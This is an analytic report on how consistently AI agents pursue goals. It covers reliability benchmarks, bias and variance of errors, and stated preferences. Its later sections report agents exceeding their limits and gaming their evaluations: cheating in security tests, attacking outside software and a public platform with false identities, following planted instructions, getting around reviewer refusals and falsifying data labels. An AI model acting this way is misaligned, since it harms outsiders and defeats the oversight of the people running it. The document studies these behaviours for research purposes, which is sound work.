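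A soft policy can meet the demand for predictable systems, because it can avoid large errors while choosing almost at random between options of nearly equal value. A shop that notices only when its AI system gets a refund wrong has little reason to prefer a harder maximizer.

Demand for identically worded answers seems to come mainly from testing and auditing, and Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its recent models despite this demand. Concerns about autonomy in Anthropic's study included AI making decisions without oversight, which suggests that many people would dislike an agent that pursued a goal by any available means. But 11.7% of respondents worried that AI was too restricted.

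### How companies make agents dependable

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study of companies that had deployed AI agents, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) call reliability the top development challenge. They define it as consistent correct behaviour over time. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use.

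The survey figure is weak evidence for that claim. Only 29 people ranked their challenges, and 11 of them (37.9%) put "core technical performance" first, a category that includes reliability but also speed, scale and computing resources. Even if those 29 people were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 56%.

The companies' actions are more informative. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance, and only one let its agent explore freely, inside an isolated test environment. Some agents could read a company's systems but not change them. In 74% of the systems for which respondents described their evaluation methods, people checked the agent's work.

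These companies gave up some capability in return for control, so they were not looking for systems that pursue a goal zealously. They also got much of their reliability from the system around the model, which reduces the pressure on developers to build reliability into the model. To choose a model, the teams usually tested the most capable ones available on their own tasks and kept the one that performed best. Companies may have loosened their limits on agents since 2025, as agents have improved.

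Some teams wanted a different kind of predictability, in which a model's behaviour stays the same from one version to the next. They paid to keep an old model running alongside its replacement because they had fitted their prompts and tests to the old model's behaviour, and the upgrade broke their workflows. A model can be predictable in this sense and still give quite random outputs from one run to the next.

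### How raters' taste for familiar text sharpens a model

People also influence models by comparing pairs of replies, which developers use to train reward models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They measure how typical a reply is by its probability under a base model, and write the reward as

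R(y) = R_true(y) + α·log π_ref(y)

where R_true is the reply's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the KL-regularized policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(R_true(y)/β)

If α is positive, the exponent on the reference policy is greater than 1, so common replies become more common relative to equally good rare ones, much as they would at a lower temperature.

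Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured α on 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The more typical reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. A reply that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, so it won about 59% of the time.

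They also looked at four other sets of preferences, using five base models. The preferred reply was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the comparison didn't control for correctness and GPT-4 supplied some of the preferences.

The measured α can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For replies of 100 tokens, α/β should therefore be 100 times smaller. The table shows how much this matters for two equally good replies that start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, with α at 0.57.

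| β | Using α for the whole reply | Using α per token, 100-token replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 61% |
| 0.02 | over 99.99% | 63% |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | 94% |

*Share of the more common reply after training.*

Read correctly, then, the measured bias is modest unless β is small.

Unlike hard maximization, this sharpening makes a model less likely to take small gains by strange means, because raters' taste for the familiar is part of the reward. In the earlier example, an unusual way to finish a task starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 against. Without the bias, it overtakes the usual way at β = 0.001 once it earns 0.0069 more reward. With the bias, and replies of 100 tokens, its real quality must be higher by about 0.046. The same bias makes the model's wording more predictable, and lowering β doesn't remove it. The bias has no such effect when a program checks the answers, as in most training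 on maths and code.

Repetitive text has causes besides typicality bias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. Collapse also isn't inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were more varied than the text they were meant to match.

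### Who needs variety

A writer who asks for ten story ideas gains little from ten versions of one idea. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes that research agents benefit from exploring more widely, and that repeated attempts at a proof help only if they follow different lines of reasoning.

Estimates of how many requests allow several valid answers differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) filtered WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, down to 37,426 short English queries and classed 26,070 of them as open-ended. Of these, 58.0% asked for creative content and 15.2% for brainstorming. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) drew on the same collection but concluded that the vast majority of its prompts do not allow several valid answers. The two papers filtered the conversations differently, and *Artificial Hivemind* counted requests to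 explain a concept as open-ended, even though someone who wants one clear explanation has little use for a second.

### How alike the answers are

Jiang and colleagues asked each model 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and measured the similarity of the answers with an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a question was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

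In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same question will be similar anyway, since they share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river.

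Humans might well do the same, because the river is among the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from 20 models and counted how many differed enough that a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing another. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 distinct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8. In a small human comparison, eight of the researchers wrote their own answers to 100 of the prompts, and these were more varied than those of most models.

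Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. Google's Gemma 2 gave 5.7 distinct answers with 2 billion parameters and 3.0 with 27 billion. Some of the small models' variety was worth little, though. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave the most distinct answers of any model, 6.7, but scored below the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 when the score also counted quality. All 20 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

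### Whether sameness or inconsistency loses customers

*NoveltyBench*'s combined score for quality and variety penalizes repetition, but Zhang, Diddee and colleagues assumed this penalty rather than observing it in users. They suppose that a user has an 80% chance of asking for another answer each time and gets nothing from a repeat. Over ten answers, a model that repeats one perfect answer then scores 2.2 out of 10, while a model that gives ten different mediocre answers, each worth 5, scores 5. If the chance of asking again were below about 50%, the repetitive model would score higher.

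The ratings that developers train on can't show much of a penalty for predictability either, because a rater compares two replies side by side and doesn't see how often a system repeats itself. Ratings can show that tastes differ. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of answers, and the judges often disagreed about which was better. Reward models matched human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. The models tend to score such answers differently, so training can create a preference that people as a group don't have. A policy close to a hard maximizer would almost always choose the higher-scoring answer, even if the gap were small.

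Users may have little reason to leave an AI system whose outputs are too similar, because much of the harm falls on other people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved the ratings of writers' individual stories but made the stories more alike. Only someone who read many of the stories would have noticed the similarity.

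Users can also get more variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts to discourage clichés or obvious answers, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask a model for several answers along with their probabilities, and report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with an ordinary request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found this no better than asking for all the answers. On questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o gave 93% of the valid answers in 100 tries when asked for all of them, and 87% when it also had to give probabilities.

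The evidence that customers reward consistency also comes mostly from what people say. Anthropic's study records stated preferences. Pan and colleagues observed actual choices, such as limiting an agent's steps or keeping an old model, but neither study measured how often customers switch systems because results vary between runs. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed replaced the outside software framework that ran their agents, but they did so to reduce their dependence on other people's code. People may also keep using a system they find unreliable. Nearly half of the lawyers in Anthropic's study had run into unreliability themselves, but lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefits to their decisions, and they were still using Claude.

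## Whether more capable models behave more consistently

Customers want an agent that gets the same good result every time, and one might expect more capable models to come closer to that. Studies of this question measure different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Agents have become much more accurate since 2024 but only slightly more consistent. In some tests, the errors of larger models on hard questions look more random than those of smaller ones. The preferences that models state became more orderly as the models improved.

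### Five runs of every task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web and handling files, and each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

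They define outcome consistency as

C = average of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the split is four to one, and 0.04 if it is three to two. (The formula in an earlier preprint gave zero to every task with mixed results, so its figures aren't comparable.)

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Overall reliability combines consistency, robustness to faults and rephrasing, and how well an agent predicts its own success. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, which makes their runs differ more. The agents also tended to choose a similar mix of actions in each run, but in a different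 order.

Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, but on τ-bench they were not significantly more consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings that make them most accurate.

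Temperature also complicates comparisons over time. Customers can't set it on reasoning models, so those ran at their default settings, while the older models without reasoning ran at zero. This could make the newer models look less consistent than they would if all the models ran at the same temperature.

The team also found that its agents could cheat on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results website, agents could read a file that contained the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and many agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The researchers removed these ways to cheat for the final version. The new models were again clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8.

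### Repeating a success and repeating a failure

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, solved only 12.9% of GAIA tasks but scored 0.84, as high as the best models, mostly because it failed consistently.

It is more informative to ask two separate questions. If one run of a task succeeds, how likely is another run to succeed? And if one run fails, how likely is another run to succeed? The published scores are enough to estimate both, if we treat the runs as independent:

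1. Since (2p̂ − 1)² equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), the score C gives the average of p̂(1 − p̂).
2. With five runs, p̂(1 − p̂) is on average 0.8 times p(1 − p), where p is the true success rate on that task. So the average of p(1 − p) is (1 − C)/3.2.
3. This is the chance that one run succeeds and another fails, in that order. Dividing it by the accuracy gives the chance that a success does not repeat. Dividing it by the error rate gives the chance that another run corrects a failure.

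GPT-5.5 has a C of 0.60 on GAIA, so p(1 − p) averages 0.125. Its accuracy is 62.8%, so another run of the same task fails 20% of the time after a success and succeeds 34% of the time after a failure. The table applies the same calculation to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku, using the tracker's pages on GAIA and each model.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Another run succeeds after a success | Another run succeeds after a failure |
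|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 61% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 80% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 64% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 89% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 93% | 26% |

Outcome consistency on GAIA hardly changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 because two changes offset each other. GPT-5.5 was much more likely to repeat a success, which raises the consistency score, but also much more likely to succeed when retrying a task it had failed, which lowers it.

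The pattern holds across the 15 models on GAIA. For the seven models with an accuracy below 35%, another run succeeds on average 67% of the time after a success and 13% after a failure. For the eight above 45%, the averages are 88% and 21%. More accurate models therefore repeat their successes more often and their failures less often.

The τ-bench figures are less certain because they come from only 26 tasks. If a model's result on a single task drops from five successes to four, its consistency score falls by about 0.025, which is most of the 0.034 gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

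### Computer-use agents

Results on the desktop tasks in OSWorld are similar. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a strong GPT-5 agent ten times on each task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so it solved about 42% of the tasks only some of the time.

In the main experiments, which used three runs per task, more accurate models again repeated their successes more often. When one run succeeded, two more runs of the same task both succeeded 87% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 79% for GPT-5 and 70% for Kimi 2.5. For three smaller models, from most to least accurate, the figures were 67%, 60% and 55%. These figures are the pass^3 scores divided by the pass^1 scores. Part of the increase is automatic, since a model that succeeds more often on every task will also repeat its successes more often. The models also ran with different scaffolds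 and temperatures.

Some of the variation comes from outside the model. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, Claude's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which was not a statistically significant change, and Kimi's hardly changed. Claude had the largest drop, perhaps because it was the most consistent model to begin with.

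They also tried to make agents consistent by giving them one plan to follow in every run. Combined with switching off random sampling, this helped one of the three smaller models a little more than switching off random sampling alone. For the Qwen model, the plan mainly undid the harm that switching off random sampling had caused.

Feedback during the task worked much better. After a failed attempt, a simulated user who knew how the grader had judged it told the agent what was wrong, and the agent could retry up to five times. This raised Kimi's pass^3 from 35.7% to 63.4%, while retries with no explanation raised it only to 49.6%. An agent with this help is no longer being consistent on its own, but the result suggests that much of what looks like randomness is uncertainty about what the user wants.

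### Splitting errors into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines what kind of mistakes capable models make. A model that keeps making the same mistake may be pursuing a wrong goal, while one whose mistakes differ from run to run is more like a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently.

They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

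Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how far individual runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where every mistake is systematic, to 1, where every mistake is inconsistent.

For multiple-choice questions, they measure error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer. The average answer is the geometric mean of the probabilities from each run, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 90% in one run and 10% in the next. Its average answer is then 50%. Its error averages 1.20 over the two runs, of which 0.69 is bias and 0.51 is variance, so error-incoherence is 42%. If the model gives the correct answer 10% both times, the error is 2.30 and error-incoherence is zero.

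For coding, they run the model's program on a set of unit tests and use squared error. If the model passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is then p. Across many tests, it equals the chance that another run would pass after one run has failed. The last column of the table above shows this chance for whole tasks.

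A model can therefore become more consistent and more incoherent at once. Suppose its success rate on every task rises from 50% to 90%. With many runs, outcome consistency rises from 0 to 0.64, and error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%. The model fails much less often, and most of its remaining failures are flukes.

### Longer reasoning goes with less predictable errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI risk, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. On one of the AI risk questions, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample.

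In all of these settings, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions tend to be harder, so this alone doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared runs of the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

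This comparison is the best evidence in the paper, because neither the difficulty of the question nor a difference in accuracy can explain it. But longer reasoning could be a result of confusion rather than its cause, since a confused model may keep reasoning because it is confused. Tests that deliberately raised the reasoning budget, the amount of thinking a model may do, suggest this. A larger budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

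In the theory of costly computation, more thinking brings an agent closer to hard maximization. Consistent with that theory, deliberately giving a model more time to think made its errors less random, but only slightly. None of these tests varied how much better one option was than another.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The Qwen3 models share an architecture and differ in size, up to 32 billion parameters, so they allow a cleaner test of scale. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy.

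The rise in inconsistency on hard questions may be a stage on the way to getting them right, and need not mean that large models are less able to pursue a goal. When a model improves on a hard question, it often goes from nearly always wrong to sometimes right, so its errors become inconsistent instead of systematic. On easy questions, the larger model gets nearly everything right, and its few remaining errors may be facts it learned wrongly. Hägele and colleagues did not test this explanation, which relies on pass/fail scoring. Their main measure for these questions uses probabilities, although they report that other measures gave qualitatively similar results.

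They also built a toy version of the problem by training small transformers to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer searched for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function that was 50 times more curved in its steepest direction than in its flattest. The models learned to write the optimizer's next step as a string of digits. In testing, each model had to continue from its own previous steps.

Larger models came closer to the lowest point, but they reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it over many steps. If that carried over to real systems, a capable model would have learned the right objective but would still make inconsistent errors in pursuing it.

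The toy models' result may not carry over to models trained with reinforcement learning. The toy models learned only by imitating correct steps, so their training didn't teach them to recover from their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning could teach this, because it grades the results of a model's own actions.

### Averaging several attempts

Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same.

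If bias and variance each make up half of a model's error, averaging 32 answers leaves all of the bias and one thirty-second of the variance. Error-incoherence falls from 50% to 3%, and the total error almost halves. A developer can therefore build a coherent system from a fairly incoherent model without retraining it, but the system will reliably repeat the model's systematic mistakes.

Averaging suits questions with a fixed set of answers, but not an agent that sends emails or deletes files, because it can't go back and take the action 31 more times. Hägele and colleagues expect other ways of correcting errors to have a similar effect, and an agent that checks its work before each irreversible step could use some of them.

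### Whether incoherent errors are reassuring

Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

RobertM disputes this in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). He says larger models were more coherent in most of the settings tested, but the abstract emphasizes the settings where they were less coherent. He also argues that the paper's technical definition of incoherence is far from the word's ordinary meaning, and that no result from the experiments would have supported conclusions about future alignment.

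The objection about the definition seems right to me because it follows from the formula. Error-incoherence counts only errors, so it doesn't measure how strongly a model optimizes when it succeeds.

If a model solves a task by ruthlessly pursuing the score, there is no error to decompose. On SWE-bench, even code written to fool the unit tests would count as a success.

Systematic errors aren't evidence of a goal either. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has high bias, but it isn't pursuing anything. Conversely, an agent with a fixed goal can produce very different results from run to run if it tries different approaches and some of them fail.

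Hägele and colleagues split bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what the developer intended. They think the second part was negligible in their experiments because the tasks had clear right answers. But they worry that it would come to dominate where the objective is badly specified, because greater capability can reduce the variance and the first kind of bias but not the second. A capable model trained on a flawed grader would then fail consistently by doing what the grader rewards. Their experiments did not test this case, which is the most important one for hard maximization.

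### Preferences that become more orderly with scale

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied what models say they prefer. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would rather see. They asked about each pair in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first. If a model always picked the first option, it chose each outcome half the time, which the researchers treated as indifference.

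They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a random spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a soft policy much like the softmax.

More capable models, measured by MMLU score, had more decisive preferences and fewer preference cycles, and fitted utilities matched their choices better. For the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the probability-weighted average utility of the possible results, which expected utility theory says they should equal. On open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

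These results fit the weaker coherence argument, that capable systems will move closer to expected-utility maximization. They don't show that exploitation or wasted resources pushed the models in that direction. Larger models may instead be more consistent because they interpret the questions more accurately or have learned a more consistent picture of what people value.

Other researchers doubt that such answers reveal stable preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the explicit and implicit preferences of leading models and found that these preferences changed considerably with the format of the question. A model can rank options consistently in one format and still rank them differently in another.

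Forced choices also can't reveal the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. A model that has no ranking between two outcomes must still name one.

### How orderly preferences and variable runs fit together

A model can produce few cycles and still answer with a lot of randomness. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes A, B and C, with equal spreads and equal gaps between neighbours, and picks the higher-ranked of two neighbours 92% of the time. By the formula above, it picks A over C 99.8% of the time. If it compares each pair once, its answers form a cycle only about 0.9% of the time, compared with 25% for a model that answers at random. But if it compares A and B twice, its two answers differ 15% of the time.

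Mistakes in carrying out a preference are a second source of variation. An agent may always prefer the cheapest flight and still click the wrong button. If it gets each step right 99.5% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 95% of ten-step tasks but only 61% of hundred-step tasks, even though its preferences are the same in both. As models improve, developers give them longer tasks, so their preferences can become more consistent while their runs vary as much as before.

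Neither the agent benchmarks nor the studies of errors measure how strongly a model responds to a small utility gap. *Utility Engineering* comes closest, since models would answer more decisively if they were becoming stricter maximizers. But its fitted utilities have no natural unit. Doubling every μ and every σ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a model with a larger utility gap between two outcomes looks the same as one that responds more sharply to the same gap. To tell them apart, an experimenter could attach a known bonus to one option, such as points that count toward the model's score, and compare how large the bonus must be before each model switches to that option.

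## How often capable agents take an advantage they were told to forgo

Evaluators have measured how often agents pursue a difficult task by an off-limits route, and the published rates for 2026 models range from zero to 64%. They have not yet attached a known bonus to one option and measured how models respond.

A hard maximizer that valued only finishing the task would take a forbidden advantage whenever it improved the chance of finishing, so its rate would be close to 100%. If it cared more about staying within the rules, its rate would be zero. Rates in between look like the result of a soft policy, but they can have other causes.

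### What a single rate can reveal

By the odds formula, the log odds that an agent takes the forbidden route equal the log odds under the reference policy plus the gain divided by β. If an agent takes the route in 29.2% of runs and the reference policy has odds of 1,000 to 1 against it, the gain must be about 6β. That could be a gain of 0.6 at β = 0.1 or 0.006 at β = 0.001, so we can't tell from this rate alone whether the agent is a fairly soft policy with a lot to gain or a near-maximizer with very little to gain.

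An average also hides differences between tasks, as it did for agents A and B in the benchmark example. An agent that cheats in 50% of runs could be a hard maximizer that benefits from cheating on only half the tasks. Running one task repeatedly helps distinguish such an agent from one with a soft policy, but only partly, because the agent's earlier actions vary between runs and it may face a different choice each time.

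### Cheating in AISI's security tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asks agents to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Each task has rules about what the agent may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the agent tries to take a shortcut that breaks the rules or lies outside the task's scope.

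All of the models sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates were 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are lower bounds, because the language model that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

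AISI found no clear trend between capability and how often models cheat, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, strongly affect the rate. This counts against the idea that capability alone makes models cheat more, but capability could still push the rate up while better alignment training pushes it down. More capable models can also solve more tasks honestly, which leaves them less to gain by cheating. A fairer comparison would use only tasks that none of the models can solve within the rules.

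Some of this cheating may not be deliberate. When AISI asked models about it afterwards, they called their action wrong less than half the time, perhaps because some had misunderstood the limits. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

AISI says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. In a June 2026 post, METR said its figures for the model's time horizon (the length of task it can complete) were not robust. Cheating can therefore distort estimates of capability, which makes it harder to tell whether more capable models cheat more.

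### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI ran a hard security challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of these runs, or 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval, but a human maintainer refused it.

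The overall rate was 8%, but it differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, in 43 attempts (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, in 35 attempts (3%). The remaining five models had none in 44 attempts combined.

AISI had intentionally given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising given the open internet access and the disabled safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. But the mistake can't explain every case, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

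The safeguards were cyber classifiers, filters that developers normally use to block dangerous activity. Because they were switched off, the 8% is a poor guide to what customers would experience. Their absence matters less for understanding how the model chooses, since a filter mainly stops an action the model has already chosen.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. According to AISI, most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from a single sustained line of activity. Mythos 5's 21% rate may therefore reflect only a few separate decisions to break the limits.

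### When agents influence one another

The same problem occurred on a much larger scale in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them (58%) joined the attack.

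If each agent had decided independently, the margin of error on that 58% would be about 3 percentage points. But if the choices of any two agents had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,200 agents would provide about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the margin of error would be about 31 points.

Agents that communicate also change each other's options. Once some have done the difficult part of an attack, joining takes less effort and is more likely to succeed. Their messages can also make joining a more probable continuation of the text, much as a few silences in Cohen and colleagues' experiment made further silence likely. Both the gain and the prior odds in the odds formula would have gone up, so a large share of the agents could have joined even if each had a soft policy.

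OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more controlled test of this influence. An agent doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board that contained improper instructions, such as a request to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't indicate how often Sol would follow such instructions in ordinary use.

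It is also unclear what the agents stood to gain from attacking Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Without knowing how much they expected this to help, nobody can tell from the 58% how strongly they responded to the expected gain.

### GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulations

After these incidents, AISI built a simulation of a difficult security test in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything the agent could reach, so no real system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on outside software 29.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5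 never did.

These figures count completed attacks, so they combine willingness with skill. They would be the same if Sol had started attacks as often as Astra but finished only about a fifth as many. Astra is certainly better at such work. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra broke into another simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. But AISI also found that Astra more often took a range of unsanctioned actions, such as deceiving developers with fake identities, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

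The prompt greatly affected how often Astra attacked. OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks before AISI's own results, reports 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) for what appears to be the same evaluation. The lower figure may reflect a different version of the test or way of counting. The instructions in those runs did not mention whether internet access was allowed. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

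The clearer instruction cut the odds of an attack by a factor of about 34, but because only two attacks remained, the true factor could be anywhere from 8 to 140. In the odds formula, a 34-fold cut is the same as making the attack worth 3.5β less. The 0.4% is therefore closer to the rate at which Astra took an advantage it had been told to forgo, and the 29.2% mostly doesn't measure disobedience, despite the headline.

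This sensitivity could come from a soft policy, in which an instruction makes an action less likely without ruling it out. It could equally come from a maximizer that became more certain about what it was allowed to do. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission before acting, which suggests that such uncertainty played a part, though Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated.

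Astra also frequently considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that nothing was real, its attack rate would be weak evidence about what it would do outside a test. But OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went out of scope.

### Tests in which the newer model does better

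On most of the other tests in its system card, Astra crossed the line less often than Sol did.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way after a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
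| The same, with a policy on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Received a serious misconduct flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed an out-of-scope attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

*All figures come from OpenAI's system card except the last row, which Help Net Security reports. The first three rows are at the highest reasoning effort.*

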